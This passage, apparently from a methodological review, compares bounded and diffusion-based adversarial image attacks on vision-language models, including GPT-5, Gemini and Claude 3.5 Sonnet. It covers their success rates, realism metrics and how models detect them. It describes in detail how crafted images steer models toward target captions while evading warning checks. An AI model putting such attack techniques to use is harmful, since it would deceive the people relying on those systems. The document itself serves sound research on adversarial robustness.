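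$$\sqrt{\frac{0.37\times0.63}{100}+\frac{0.35\times0.65}{100}}\approx0.068$$

or about 7 points, so a lead of 2 points means nothing. The other three leads were 5 points on Gemini (17% to 12%), 1 on Microsoft's Copilot (26% to 25%) and 8 on Baidu's ERNIE Bot (58% to 50%), each at most slightly more than its standard error. All four point the same way, but their average is 4 points with a standard error of about 3, even if one treats the four models as independent. The two attacks presumably used the same photographs, and counting the photographs on which only one of them succeeded would give a sharper test. Guo and colleagues report only the totals.

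They also ran a test with a single surrogate, ViT-B/32, and there the bounded SIA did slightly better on three of four victims. The scores are similarities between the victim's answer and the target caption, computed with CLIP's text encoder, and not success rates:

| | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | Img2LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA-Ens | 0.7473 | 0.5330 | 0.5923 | 0.5393 |
| AdvDiffVLM | 0.6982 | 0.5279 | 0.5793 | 0.5402 |

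An unaltered photograph already scores 0.4931 on BLIP-2 and 0.5288 on Img2LLM, so on those two victim models the test mostly compares two attacks that failed. On LLaVA both attacks had some effect, and SIA had more. If the diffusion model's prior over natural images were what makes an attack transfer to unseen models, it should have helped most in this test, where the surrogate gives the least guidance. But AdvDiffVLM leads only when four encoders guide it.

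### The re-test on GPT-5

Yao and colleagues kept the source photographs but changed nearly everything else about the experiment. Their targets were real MSCOCO photographs, and their surrogates were PSI's three CLIP encoders. They asked each victim model to describe the attack image and the target image in 30 words each, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.3 or more counted as a success.

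This comparison covers two bounded attacks from 2025, M-Attack and FOA, that Guo and colleagues could not have included. Both use random crops, and FOA aligns local features as well as global ones. All bounded attacks had a cap of 16/255.

| | MiniGPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (bounded) | 8.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| AdvDiffVLM (diffusion) | 29.1% | 13.1% | 14.9% | 13.0% | 4.5% |
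| M-Attack (bounded) | 82.4% | 73.8% | 71.4% | 77.9% | 12.4% |
| FOA (bounded) | 84.7% | 75.8% | 73.5% | 80.0% | 14.6% |
| PSI (diffusion) | 85.1% | 78.6% | 75.8% | 81.4% | 21.8% |

AdvDiffVLM trails M-Attack by about 61 points on GPT-5. Within a year, a better bounded attack improved transfer several times as much as using unrestricted images did. AdvDiffVLM still beats AttackVLM, the bounded attack with the most similar objective, on all five models.

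PSI comes first everywhere, but its lead over FOA is small on four of the five models. Yao and colleagues don't state how many images they used, but they report a rate of 0.1%, which requires at least 667 images because one success among fewer would round to 0.2% or more. With 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference between PSI and FOA on GPT-5 would be about 1.9 points, so the 2.8-point lead is suggestive but not decisive. The lead in stealthy successes is clearer, at 62.8% to 56.5%. PSI leads by 7 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 10 on a BLIP-2 with a hardened encoder (64.3% to 54.4%). If diffusion helps transfer, it seems to help most on models that are hard to fool.

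The threshold of 0.3 is lenient. In the judge's instructions, ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 mean "related theme but not highly similar", and only ratings of 0.5 or above mean that the two texts share a subject. If the target shows a man flying a kite in a park and the victim describes people having a picnic on a lawn, the answer could well score 0.3 without mentioning a kite. Under Guo and colleagues' rule, the same answer would fail if the kite were the main object. Unrelated descriptions must still rarely pass the 0.3 threshold, since AttackVLM reached only 0.4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the threshold counts both answers that fully match the target and answers that only resemble it, and their proportions could differ between attacks. PSI transfers the main subject and loses finer detail, so a threshold of 0.7 might widen or narrow its lead.

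The stealthy rate also depends on a keyword rule: the judge gives a rating of 0 to any answer with a warning term such as "overlay", "tampered" or "artifact". A correct description of an artifact in a museum would therefore fail the check. That should be rare and affect all the attacks about equally.

### Which part of PSI does the work

PSI differs from AttackVLM in two large ways. It compares selected crops where AttackVLM compares whole images, and it works inside a diffusion model where AttackVLM changes pixels under a cap. Yao and colleagues removed each part in turn and measured success on GPT-5. Their ablations and their results for older attacks nearly fill a grid:

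| What the attack compares | Bounded at 16/255 | With a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image with whole target | AttackVLM: 3.0% | PSI with a fixed target: 22.8% |
| Random crops | M-Attack: 73.8% | PSI with random crops: 71.3% |
| PSI's selected crops | PSI without diffusion: 75.5% | PSI: 78.6% |

In both columns, switching from whole images to crops adds 49 to 72 points. The diffusion model adds 20 points in the top row, subtracts 2.5 in the middle row and adds 3.1 in the bottom row. Nearly all of PSI's transfer on GPT-5 therefore comes from comparing crops instead of whole images, and an attacker who uses an ordinary pixel cap without the diffusion model gets almost the same success rate.

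The most important result for the claim that unrestricted images transfer better comes from the PSI paper itself. Yao and colleagues conclude that the diffusion framework is indispensable for combining transferability with stealthiness. This claim is weaker than saying that diffusion makes the attack transfer, and the table supports it better. Without diffusion, the stealthy success rate falls from 62.8% to 57.0%, and BRISQUE, a score for noise and blur, rises from 22 to 51.

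The top row is the best remaining evidence for diffusion as a source of transfer. An attack that compares whole images rises from 3.0% to 22.8% with diffusion, which agrees with AdvDiffVLM's lead over the bounded attacks of 2024, since those also compared whole images. Plausibly, a diffusion model and a good set of crops each stop the attack from settling on a pattern that only the surrogates respond to, so adding one brings little once the other is in place.

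However, only the bottom row of the grid compares the same attack with and without diffusion, because AttackVLM and M-Attack are separate programs with their own step sizes and numbers of steps. Even that row changes two things, since the version without diffusion also has a pixel cap. The fixed-target version of PSI probably kept a guidance scale and clipping threshold chosen for crops, so a retuned version might do better than 22.8%.

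On GPT-5, the size of the diffusion model's contribution also depends on the cap. When Yao and colleagues lowered the cap to 12/255, success without diffusion fell from 75.5% to 65.5%, and PSI's lead grew from 3 points to 13. They report BRISQUE for the capped versions but not LPIPS, so we don't know which cap would make the changes equally visible in both kinds of image. M-Attack had an LPIPS of 0.209 at 16/255, compared with 0.192 for PSI. If the capped PSI had the same LPIPS as M-Attack, and LPIPS grew in proportion to the cap, a cap of about 14.7/255 would match PSI. Interpolating between the two measured success rates then gives about 72%, which would leave PSI about 6 points ahead. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that diffusion helps much less than crops do.

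### A second re-test, at two caps

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also compare AdvDiffVLM with newer bounded attacks in *SGHA-Attack*. They too have an interest in the result, because they propose a bounded attack of their own. Xiaojun Jia co-wrote both this paper and the AdvDiffVLM paper, so the team is unlikely to have misunderstood the older method, but the test isn't fully independent.

For commercial models they used 100 random pairs of image and target text and an ensemble of three CLIP encoders. They ran M-Attack at two strengths, with a cap of 8/255 for 100 iterations and a cap of 16/255 for 300. The table gives the targeted success rates, as judged by GPT-4:

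| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack at 8/255 | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 12% | 8% | 9% |
| M-Attack at 16/255 | 47% | 45% | 7% |
| SGHA-Attack at 16/255 | 79% | 67% | 26% |

AdvDiffVLM beats M-Attack at the smaller cap on all three models but loses badly at the larger cap on two of them. The choice of cap can therefore determine which attack wins, although the number of iterations also changed and may explain part of the difference. On Claude 3.5, the 2-point gap between AdvDiffVLM and the stronger M-Attack is well within the noise for 100 images.

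AdvDiffVLM had low success even though it changed the image more than M-Attack did. Its average PSNR, the logarithmic measure of squared pixel difference, was 23.4 decibels, compared with 28.8 for M-Attack at 16/255. These figures correspond to typical (root-mean-square) changes of about 17 and 9 brightness levels out of 255. The typical change in an AdvDiffVLM image was therefore larger than the 16 levels that M-Attack allows for any value.

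AdvDiffVLM also made GPT-4o give a wrong description for 61% of the images, but the description matched the target for only 12%. For M-Attack at 8/255, the figures were 32% and 4%. AdvDiffVLM often stops the victim model from describing the source image correctly without making it describe the target. Guo and colleagues anticipated a similar problem, noting that an image has many valid descriptions, so a VLM under attack can give another one and defeat an attack that aims for a single text.

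Wang, Luo and colleagues' results on open models show how much a ranking depends on the set-up. On MiniGPT-4, AdvDiffVLM reached 31.5%, close to the 29.1% in Yao and colleagues' test and about half the 58.6% in its own paper. But the two bounded attacks ranked in the opposite order from Yao and colleagues' test. M-Attack reached 7.9%, compared with 82.4% in that test, and the version of AttackVLM that matches image to image reached 81.0%, compared with 8.9%.

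The bounded attacks had half the usual cap in this test, which may explain M-Attack's fall but not AttackVLM's rise. The choice of surrogate probably explains the rise. Wang, Luo and colleagues describe settings for backbones up to ViT-G, and MiniGPT-4 has a ViT-G/14 encoder. If the surrogate was the same encoder or a close relative, AttackVLM's images barely had to transfer, and overfitting to the surrogate helped. AdvDiffVLM's figure on LLaVA fell even further between papers, from 91.2% to 25.4%, although both teams used a LLaVA with a Vicuna language model. Differences in language model size, judge and surrogates may all have contributed.

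The newest victim model in these experiments is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. How the attacks rank on models released in 2026 is therefore an open question. The ranking changed so much between these tests that it may not hold for newer models.

### What else is unequal

The most obvious inequality is how much each attack may change a pixel. In the DiffAttack image that Chen and colleagues show, the largest change is 214 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 16 for the bounded attacks. A bounded attack competing with DiffAttack on a classifier, or with AdvDiffVLM on a VLM, must rely on much smaller changes to individual pixels.

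The attacks also use different amounts of outside information. A bounded attack gets the surrogates and the two images. AdvDiffVLM also gets the photograph's correct label, which it uses for its mask, and a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Its source photographs come from a set made to be compatible with ImageNet, so the diffusion model was trained on the kind of picture the attack has to imitate. PSI uses Stable Diffusion and SAM, a model that outlines objects. An attacker can download all of these models, so using them is fair when asking which attack is the most dangerous. But they confound any test of whether dropping the pixel cap improves transfer.

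Both teams also tested their settings on the same victims that appear in their main results. Guo and colleagues chose the guidance scale, clipping threshold, depth and patch size after tests on UniDiffuser, BLIP-2, LLaVA and Img2LLM, and the number of passes after tests on four of the five victims. Yao and colleagues varied PSI's settings on MiniGPT-4 and GPT-5. The bounded attacks in Guo and colleagues' comparison had one fixed set of settings, with no comparable search against these victims. This favours the new method, though it is hard to guess by how much. Testing settings on the victims also fits badly with PSI's threat model, in which the attacker can't query the victim.

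In Guo and colleagues' experiment, on the other hand, the bounded attack SIA-CWA had more computing time than AdvDiffVLM. SIA-CWA took 732 seconds for 300 iterations, so it could finish only about 57 in AdvDiffVLM's 139 seconds. Giving AdvDiffVLM 732 seconds would allow about 52 passes, but its gains flatten out after ten. At equal time, AdvDiffVLM's lead over SIA-CWA would probably be larger than the published one. The plain Ens attack needed only 69 seconds, but it hardly ever worked. Yao and colleagues report no running times, so nobody can make the same adjustment for PSI, M-Attack and FOA.

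Research on classifiers has similar problems. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran over a hundred attacks in a shared framework and warn that comparisons between different categories of attack may mislead. They point out that attacks from different categories can be combined, as PSI does with crops and a diffusion model, so researchers should also test how well they work together. They also ask researchers to report how much computation an attack uses, because many recent attacks gain their transfer by averaging gradients over many copies of an image. Finally, they ask researchers to save images in an ordinary file format before testing them, since an attacker can't use an image that exists only as unrounded numbers in a computer's memory.

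Their benchmark tests all untargeted attacks made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate against the same 13 models and defences. DiffAttack's average success rate was 48.2%, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM, a standard bounded attack with momentum, and 67.9% for GRA, a more recent bounded attack. The benchmark's default cap is 16/255. If the cap also applied to DiffAttack, the 48.2% is for a restricted version of the attack that Chen and colleagues designed. If it didn't, GRA outperformed DiffAttack by almost 20 points despite being bounded.

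### Why equal caps would not be fair either

The diffusion attacks should not have to run under a 16/255 cap as well, because it would restrict them much more than it restricts a bounded attack. A pixel norm can be large even when a viewer sees almost no change, as with the slightly rotated photograph. Moving the edge of a dark object on a white background by a single pixel, for example, breaks the cap.

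Diffusion models make changes of this kind even without an attack. Encoding a photograph into a latent and decoding it again slightly alters its fine edges and textures. Some of AdvDiffVLM's typical change of 17 levels must come from this and from the noise added at the start of each pass. A fair comparison would measure that part separately, by running the same denoising steps with the guidance turned off.

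Chen and colleagues make the stronger argument that the pixel cap itself hurts transfer. In their view, optimisation under a pixel norm produces high-frequency noise, which is a sign of overfitting to the surrogate. Unrestricted attacks can use large patterns that follow the content of the picture, and different models are more likely to respond to these patterns in the same way. If that is right, the cap limits both the strength of a bounded attack and the kind of change it can make.

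The argument is plausible for the attacks they had in mind, but M-Attack and PSI without diffusion are counterexamples to the general version. Both stay within 16/255 and succeed for about three quarters of images on GPT-5. When Yao and colleagues amplified M-Attack's changes, they found recognisable giraffe patterns rather than noise. A cap of 16/255 allows large patterns as long as they are faint.

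### Whether natural images transfer better

In the PRO experiment behind PSI's naturalness term, success on GPT-5 rose from 14.7% to 36.2% to 52.3% across three bins. The experiment pooled the images of all seven older attacks, and that mixture alone could produce the trend.

The trend could appear even if naturalness had no effect on the success of any one attack. M-Attack and FOA succeed for about 75% of images, and the other five attacks for about 11% on average. Without an effect of naturalness, a bin's success rate would depend only on the share of its images that come from M-Attack and FOA. The three observed rates would follow if that share were 6% in the lowest bin, 40% in the middle one and 65% in the highest. Many combinations of bin sizes would make these shares average to 29%, the two attacks' overall share of the images. The exact shares may differ, because this experiment used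 different target images from the main comparison.

The quality scores don't support the argument either. AdvDiffVLM and PSI have nearly the same BRISQUE (22.6 and 22.1), but AdvDiffVLM succeeds on 13.1% of images and PSI on 78.6%. PSI without diffusion has a much worse BRISQUE (51.5) and still succeeds on 75.5%. This doesn't refute the claim about PRO, because BRISQUE and PRO measure different things, but it does show that an image free of noise and blur can transfer badly and a noisy one can transfer well.

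A proper test would bin each attack's images separately. If the more natural images succeeded more often within M-Attack, AdvDiffVLM and each of the other attacks, the mixture of attacks could no longer explain the trend. The bins would also need the same source-target pairs, because some pairs are easier than others. One could control for this by making several versions of one attack image, with the same surrogate similarity but different PRO scores, and checking whether the more natural versions fool GPT-5 more often.

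### A fairer experiment

The grid above is close to the right experiment, and a team with the code for these attacks could complete it. The idea is to vary one thing at a time:

- The objective. Run every attack with whole images, with random crops and with PSI's selected crops.
- The way of changing the image. Run each objective on pixels under an $\ell_\infty$ cap, on pixels under an LPIPS cap and inside a diffusion model. The LPIPS cap is important because it drops the pixel norm without bringing in a diffusion model, so it separates the two changes that PSI's ablation makes together.
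- The strength. Run each combination at several caps or guidance scales, from barely visible to obvious.

Each combination then gives a curve of success rate against perceptual distance from the source, and one can compare the curves at the same distance. This avoids the problem in the M-Attack comparison, where AdvDiffVLM was a single point between two caps. Diffusion helps transfer if its curve lies above the others throughout, but only at some levels of visible change if the curves cross. LPIPS is the obvious choice for the distance, but it has flaws, so human judges should also assess a sample of the images.

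Yao and colleagues matched the visible change in this way when they compared PSI with a single push to the latent. Doing the same for PSI with and without diffusion would have answered much of the question.

All attacks should use the same surrogates, and the comparison should be repeated with different surrogate sets, because AdvDiffVLM's advantage over SIA disappeared with one encoder. No surrogate should share an encoder with a victim. Each attack should get the same running time on the same graphics card, or the paper should at least plot success against time. The experimenters should tune every attack with the same amount of searching on one group of victims, and report results on a separate group.

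The full distribution of similarity ratings would be more useful than the share above 0.3, since readers could then apply their own threshold. The paper should also score the unaltered source photographs with the same judge to show how often a match happens by chance. The sample has to be large enough too, because with success rates near 77%, a gap of 3.1 points between PSI with and without diffusion equals two standard errors only with about 1,500 images per attack. Using the same source and target pairs for both attacks and counting the pairs on which only one succeeds would probably reduce that number, because many pairs are easy or hard for every attack.

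## How realism is judged

The pixel cap of a bounded attack is also an argument that the image still shows what the source showed. An unrestricted attack has to establish this some other way, and Guo and colleagues and Yao and colleagues do it mostly with scores that a program computes from the images. The scores measure different things, because papers on these attacks use words like "natural" and "imperceptible" for at least four properties:

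- Closeness to the source. The altered piano looks like the original photograph of the piano.
- Freedom from visible noise. The picture has no grain, blotches or coloured fringes, whatever it shows.
- Likeness to natural images as a group. A collection of attack images has the same statistics as a collection of photographs.
- A scene that makes sense. The objects, shadows and perspective fit together.

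An image can be close to its source, free of visible noise, or plausible as a scene without being all three. A photograph of a different piano is noise-free and plausible, but it isn't close to the source. A faintly grainy copy of the source is close and plausible, but the grain may be visible. A clean picture of the same piano with one leg ending in mid-air is close to the source and noise-free, but the scene is impossible.

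### What the scores compute

SSIM (structural similarity) compares the attack image with its source in small windows. For each window it uses the mean brightness $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of both images, and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ between them:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable in dark or flat windows. The picture's score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

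Suppose an attack adds random noise with a typical size of $n=9$ brightness levels, about what M-Attack's changes come to at a cap of 16/255. The noise is unrelated to the picture and leaves the mean alone, so the formula reduces to

$$\frac{2\sigma_x^2+C_2}{2\sigma_x^2+n^2+C_2}$$

where $C_2$ is usually 58.5. On fur, with a brightness variation of $\sigma_x=40$ levels, this gives 0.98. On an almost blank wall with $\sigma_x=2$ it gives 0.45. People also notice noise more easily on a blank wall, so SSIM behaves sensibly here. It behaves badly when things move. If a pattern of stripes one pixel wide shifts sideways by one pixel, the covariance changes sign and SSIM falls almost to −1, although a viewer could hardly tell the two pictures apart.

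LPIPS also needs the source. It passes both images through a network trained to recognise objects, rescales the features at every location to length 1, and adds up the weighted squared differences:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot\big(\hat\phi^{\,l}_{hw}(x)-\hat\phi^{\,l}_{hw}(x')\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat\phi^{\,l}_{hw}$ are the rescaled features of layer $l$ at location $(h,w)$, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. The weights $w_l$ come from experiments in which people saw a small patch and two distorted copies and chose the copy that looked more like the original. LPIPS therefore partly reflects human judgement, but of patches of 64 by 64 pixels, which is weak evidence of how people judge whole scenes. LPIPS scores also depend on the choice of network.

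BRISQUE scores one image without its source. It subtracts from each pixel the average brightness of its neighbourhood and divides by the local variation:

$$\hat I(i,j)=\frac{I(i,j)-\mu(i,j)}{\sigma(i,j)+1}$$

In undistorted photographs the resulting values roughly follow a bell curve. Noise, blur and compression change the shape of that curve and the relations between neighbouring values. BRISQUE describes both with 36 numbers, and a regression model fitted to people's ratings of distorted photographs turns these numbers into a single score, where lower is better. Because the calculation is entirely local, the piano with its leg in mid-air can score as well as a real one.

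FID compares two sets of images. It passes each set through a recognition network, takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A single picture has no covariance, so it has no FID either.

| Score | What it compares | Property it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
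| SSIM | The attack image with its source, window by window | Closeness to the source | Higher |
| LPIPS | The attack image with its source, in a network's features | Closeness to the source | Lower |
| BRISQUE | One image with the local statistics of ordinary photographs | Freedom from visible noise | Lower |
| FID | A set of images with a reference set | Likeness to natural images as a group | Lower |

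No score in the table measures whether a scene makes sense.

### Where the scores disagree

Guo and colleagues report all four scores for their attacks, and the ranking depends on the score. In the table, SSA, SIA and AdvDiffuser use a plain ensemble of the four encoders. SSA is a bounded attack that varies the image's frequency content while computing gradients. The two single-pass rows come from a separate test of the mask.

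| | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-Ens (bounded) | 0.669 | 0.332 | 110.5 | 66.9 |
| SIA-Ens (bounded) | 0.693 | 0.299 | 117.3 | 55.6 |
| AdvDiffuser | 0.652 | 0.307 | 115.5 | 14.6 |
| AdvDiffVLM, ten passes | 0.699 | 0.293 | 107.4 | 33.0 |
| AdvDiffVLM, one pass | 0.719 | 0.236 | 96.1 | 16.8 |
| AdvDiffVLM, one pass, no mask | 0.713 | 0.269 | 111.9 | 16.9 |

AdvDiffuser's BRISQUE score is less than half of AdvDiffVLM's (lower is better), a gap that Guo and colleagues call marginal. They still judge AdvDiffuser's images worse to look at, and their explanation is reasonable. AdvDiffuser preserves the subject but changes its surroundings a lot, and the new surroundings are smooth and free of noise. BRISQUE scores an image without comparing it to the original, so it doesn't penalize a changed background. SSIM does make that comparison, and AdvDiffuser's is the lowest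 in the table. But the researchers' judgement of how the images look is about a competitor's method and rests on a figure with a few examples.

They also describe AdvDiffVLM as significantly better than the other attacks on SSIM, LPIPS and FID. Its lead over SIA-Ens is only 0.007 on SSIM and 0.006 on LPIPS, and they give standard deviations for success rates but not for these scores. The two attacks are practically tied on closeness to the source image. AdvDiffVLM's real advantage over the bounded attacks is on BRISQUE, which means its images contain less noise.

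The mask improves LPIPS by 0.033 and FID by about 16 points, but barely changes SSIM and BRISQUE. These gains are modest, as one would expect from pasting small squares of the source back in. Going from one pass to ten worsens all four scores and nearly doubles BRISQUE. On every score except FID, this loss is larger than the mask's gain. The paper's introduction says the repetition improves visual quality, which its own tables contradict.

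#### The same attack in two papers

AdvDiffVLM has a BRISQUE of 33.0 and an LPIPS of 0.293 in its own paper, but 22.6 and 0.214 in Yao and colleagues' comparison. Much of the LPIPS difference probably comes from how the two teams measured it. Both teams also ran SSA-CWA, a bounded attack, with the same cap of 16/255. Its LPIPS was 0.367 in AdvDiffVLM's paper and 0.243 in Yao and colleagues' comparison, and its BRISQUE fell from 67.7 to 57.1, although a bounded attack at a fixed cap has much less room to become gentler. The teams may have used different image sizes or a different network inside LPIPS. Yao and colleagues may also have run a gentler version of AdvDiffVLM, since it succeeded less often in their tests. LPIPS values from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

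In Yao and colleagues' table, M-Attack, a bounded attack, stays slightly closer to the source photograph than AdvDiffVLM (0.209 against 0.214), but its images have visible grain and a BRISQUE of 47.7. AdvDiffVLM's images have little grain. PSI has the best scores on both measures, with 0.192 for distance from the source and 22.1 for BRISQUE.

Which realism score matters depends on whether the viewer knows the source image. A content moderator looking at an uploaded picture has never seen the source, so noise or an impossible scene can make the picture look fake, but a difference from the source can't. Closeness to the source matters when the viewer knows the original, for example when a photographer finds an altered copy of her own picture. It also matters indirectly, because it is the easiest evidence that the edit hasn't changed the subject, such as turning a piano into something else.

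#### Trouble with FID

Chen and colleagues use FID to indicate whether people would notice DiffAttack's changes. They measure it against the ImageNet validation set, and the 1,000 unaltered photographs already score 57.8. This is partly because 1,000 images are too few to determine the covariance matrix of the 2,048 features that the usual network computes per image. An attack's score is therefore meaningful only relative to 57.8.

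With ResNet-50 as surrogate, DiffAttack's FID is 4.8 points above that of the clean photographs. The difference is 5.6 points for ReColorAdv, which recolours the picture; 8.2 for TI-FGSM, a bounded attack whose noise Chen and colleagues call noticeable; and 40 for PI-FGSM, another bounded attack. FID therefore identifies the worst attack, but the 3.4-point gap between the "indistinguishable" DiffAttack and the "noticeable" TI-FGSM is weak evidence for a claim about what people can see.

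The FID scores in the ObjectAdv paper are harder to interpret. For DiffAttack, Zhao, Liang and colleagues report 62.60 with ResNet-50 as surrogate and 63.90 with VGG-19, exactly the figures in Chen and colleagues' paper. For ObjectAdv they report 26.79, which is 31 points lower than the score for unaltered photographs. It is hard to believe that the attacked images resemble ImageNet more than the unaltered photographs do. They probably copied DiffAttack's figures and computed the others against a different reference, such as the source photographs. If so, the FID comparison with DiffAttack is meaningless, and the mismatch may also explain why DiffAttack did so badly under their FID filter. They also don't explain how they used FID, which scores sets of images, to pass or reject single images.

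In their results, AdvDiff's pictures hardly resemble the sources, with an SSIM of 0.27 and an LPIPS of 0.70, but its FID of 43.2 is among the best in the table because it makes new pictures of about the right kind. Its average success over six classifiers is 68.5% without a filter, 50.9% if the images must pass on FID, and 0.5% if they must pass on PSNR, which compares images pixel by pixel. AdvDiff could therefore count as a good attack for someone who wants natural pictures but a complete failure for someone who wants the original photograph back.

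Yao and colleagues leave out FID, citing work that found it unsuitable for adversarial images. That is defensible given the problems above, but it means they don't measure how close PSI's images are, as a group, to natural images. This gap matters because PSI's main theoretical claim is that staying close to the distribution of natural images makes an attack transfer.

### Asking a model whether the image looks odd

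A VLM, like a person, can report that an image looks strange, so Yao and colleagues check whether the victim model's description of an image mentions anything suspicious. They also ask models directly whether an image is adversarial.

The check on descriptions produces the stealthy success rate, which excludes answers with warning terms such as "overlay", "noise pattern", "adversarial" and "perturbed". The judge, GPT-4o, works from a list of these terms and is told that the list isn't complete.

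The rule can reject a fair caption, such as one that mentions the coloured overlay on a weather map, but it probably more often passes a caption it should reject. An answer that describes "a dreamlike double exposure" or "a piano with odd markings" contains none of the listed terms, and whether it fails depends on how freely GPT-4o extends the list. The victim models were also limited to 30 words, so they may have left out oddities they detected.

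Yao and colleagues call an attack stealthy if a human user could not tell its output from a natural response. But GPT-5's answer about a horse and carriage is suspicious to a user who can see that the image shows a piano, however natural the wording. The definition fits a user who reads the answer without looking at the image, or a pipeline with no person in it.

Yao and colleagues report stealthy and ordinary success rates separately, so readers can divide one by the other to find the share of successes that came with a warning. The table lists this share alongside the image scores and the direct detection test. AnyAttack is a bounded attack that uses a pretrained generator network to make its pixel changes.

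| | BRISQUE | LPIPS | GPT-5's successful answers with a warning | Flagged by GPT-5 when asked | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 68.3 | 0.478 | 54% | 100% | 97% |
| FOA | 50.4 | 0.217 | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| M-Attack | 47.7 | 0.209 | 26% | 97% | 1% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 22.6 | 0.214 | 32% | 93% | 1% |
| PSI | 22.1 | 0.192 | 20% | 82% | 0% |

AdvDiffVLM's images have about as little noise as PSI's, but GPT-5 added a warning in about a third of AdvDiffVLM's successes, slightly more often than with M-Attack. That difference could be chance, since AdvDiffVLM succeeded on only 13% of the images. Still, a low BRISQUE score clearly didn't prevent GPT-5's warnings. PSI does best in this column, but its lead depends on the victim model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 30% of PSI's successes came with a warning, compared with 29% for FOA and 21% for M-Attack.

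#### The detection test

In the direct test, Yao and colleagues told each model that it was a judge of adversarial images and asked for the probability that somebody had manipulated the picture. The prompt lists signs to look for: unnatural fine noise, rainbow-like edges, banding, checkerboard patterns, implausible lighting and shadows, wrong perspective, and textures that are too sharp or too blurred. It also names common techniques such as pattern overlays and stickers. A picture with a probability above 0.8 counts as adversarial.

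When asked directly, GPT-5 flagged 93% of AdvDiffVLM's images and 82% of PSI's. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 96% and 85%, and Grok-4 flagged 91% and 85%. None of the models flagged an unaltered image. PSI, which is promoted as stealthy, was the hardest attack for these three models to detect, but each still flagged more than four in five of its images. Without the direct question, GPT-5 gave a warning in only a fifth of its successful answers. It can apparently notice that something is wrong with most of these images, but it usually doesn't mention it when asked for a description.

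The reasons that the models gave for flagging PSI's images mostly concern the scene:

- unnatural relationships between objects
- unclear separation of foreground and background
- textures that don't agree with the edges of objects
- mismatched perspective
- distorted shapes

These failures involve a property that none of the four scores measures. Yao and colleagues conclude that attack images can be free of visible pixel noise and still lack coherence. The reasons given call for some caution because the prompt itself suggests mentioning perspective and texture, so a model that found an image odd for another reason might have put it in those terms. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, since it led to no false alarms on clean photographs.

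The test doesn't include photographs that went through Stable Diffusion and back without an attack, which would be an important control. If GPT-5 also flagged these copies, it would be detecting the diffusion model rather than the attack, and it would raise false alarms on many harmless pictures edited with similar tools. Yao and colleagues don't state how many images they used, but the percentages are all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 per attack. With 100 clean images and no false alarms, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. They also don't explain how they counted answers between 0.4 and 0.8, which the prompt labels "uncertain".

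Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged between 0% and 4% of the images from every attack except AnyAttack, where it flagged 97%. Yao and colleagues show an image with clearly visible high-frequency noise that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged to be clean. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the hardest model to fool, and they see a trade-off between robustness and detection, in which a model that ignores small perturbations answers correctly but can't report tampering, while a sensitive model notices the perturbation but is fooled by it. The trade-off is plausible, but the evidence for it includes only one robust model.

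On the same PSI images, one model's detection rate was 82% and another's was 0%, so a VLM's verdict on realism can't replace a person's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed noise that people see, and GPT-5 may well flag things that people would never notice.

### Studies with people

Early studies of unrestricted attacks on classifiers used human judges. In the 2018 study by Song and colleagues, the workers' majority vote matched the intended label for most of the generated digits. People also picked the generated digit out of a pair 76.8% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the attack with capped perturbations.

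Guessing between two pictures already gives 50%, so the figures look milder than they are. If a viewer really notices the generated picture a share $d$ of the time and guesses otherwise, the share of correct choices is

$$p=d+\frac{1-d}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=2p-1$$

With $p=0.768$, people noticed the generated digit about 54% of the time, compared with 86% for the capped attack, where $p=0.929$. The study also shows that labelling a digit and spotting a fake are different tasks, since people can agree both that a digit is a 7 and that it is fake.

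Neither of the diffusion papers on VLMs reports a study with people. Guo and colleagues rely on their four scores and on pictures. Yao and colleagues write that PSI's images have "no perceptible artifacts to human eyes" and that the method is superior in "imperceptibility to humans", but they support both claims only with BRISQUE, LPIPS and a few example images. They invite readers to test screenshots of the examples, but on GPT-5 rather than on people. The newer classifier paper on ObjectAdv reports six quality scores and also has no human viewers.

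Two of PSI's scores, LPIPS and BRISQUE, were fitted to people's judgements. But those people judged ordinary distortions such as blur, noise and compression, not changes like a faint giraffe pattern on a shoe's leather. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the scores to predict what a viewer would say about such a change.

### When the target is really in the picture

An adversarial image has to cause a mistake, which the 2018 definition treats as a disagreement between the model and people. This is easy to overlook when changes are unrestricted. Chen and colleagues found that Natural Color Fool (NCF), an attack on classifiers that recolours objects, did far better on a set of bird photographs than elsewhere. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, it lowered the average accuracy of other classifiers from 77.6% to 18.3% on the birds, but only from 74.9% to 42.2% on a set of cars. Many of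 the bird species, such as the clay-coloured sparrow and the black-throated sparrow, differ in colour. Chen and colleagues concluded that NCF had changed the true species in many pictures, so the classifiers were right to change their answers.

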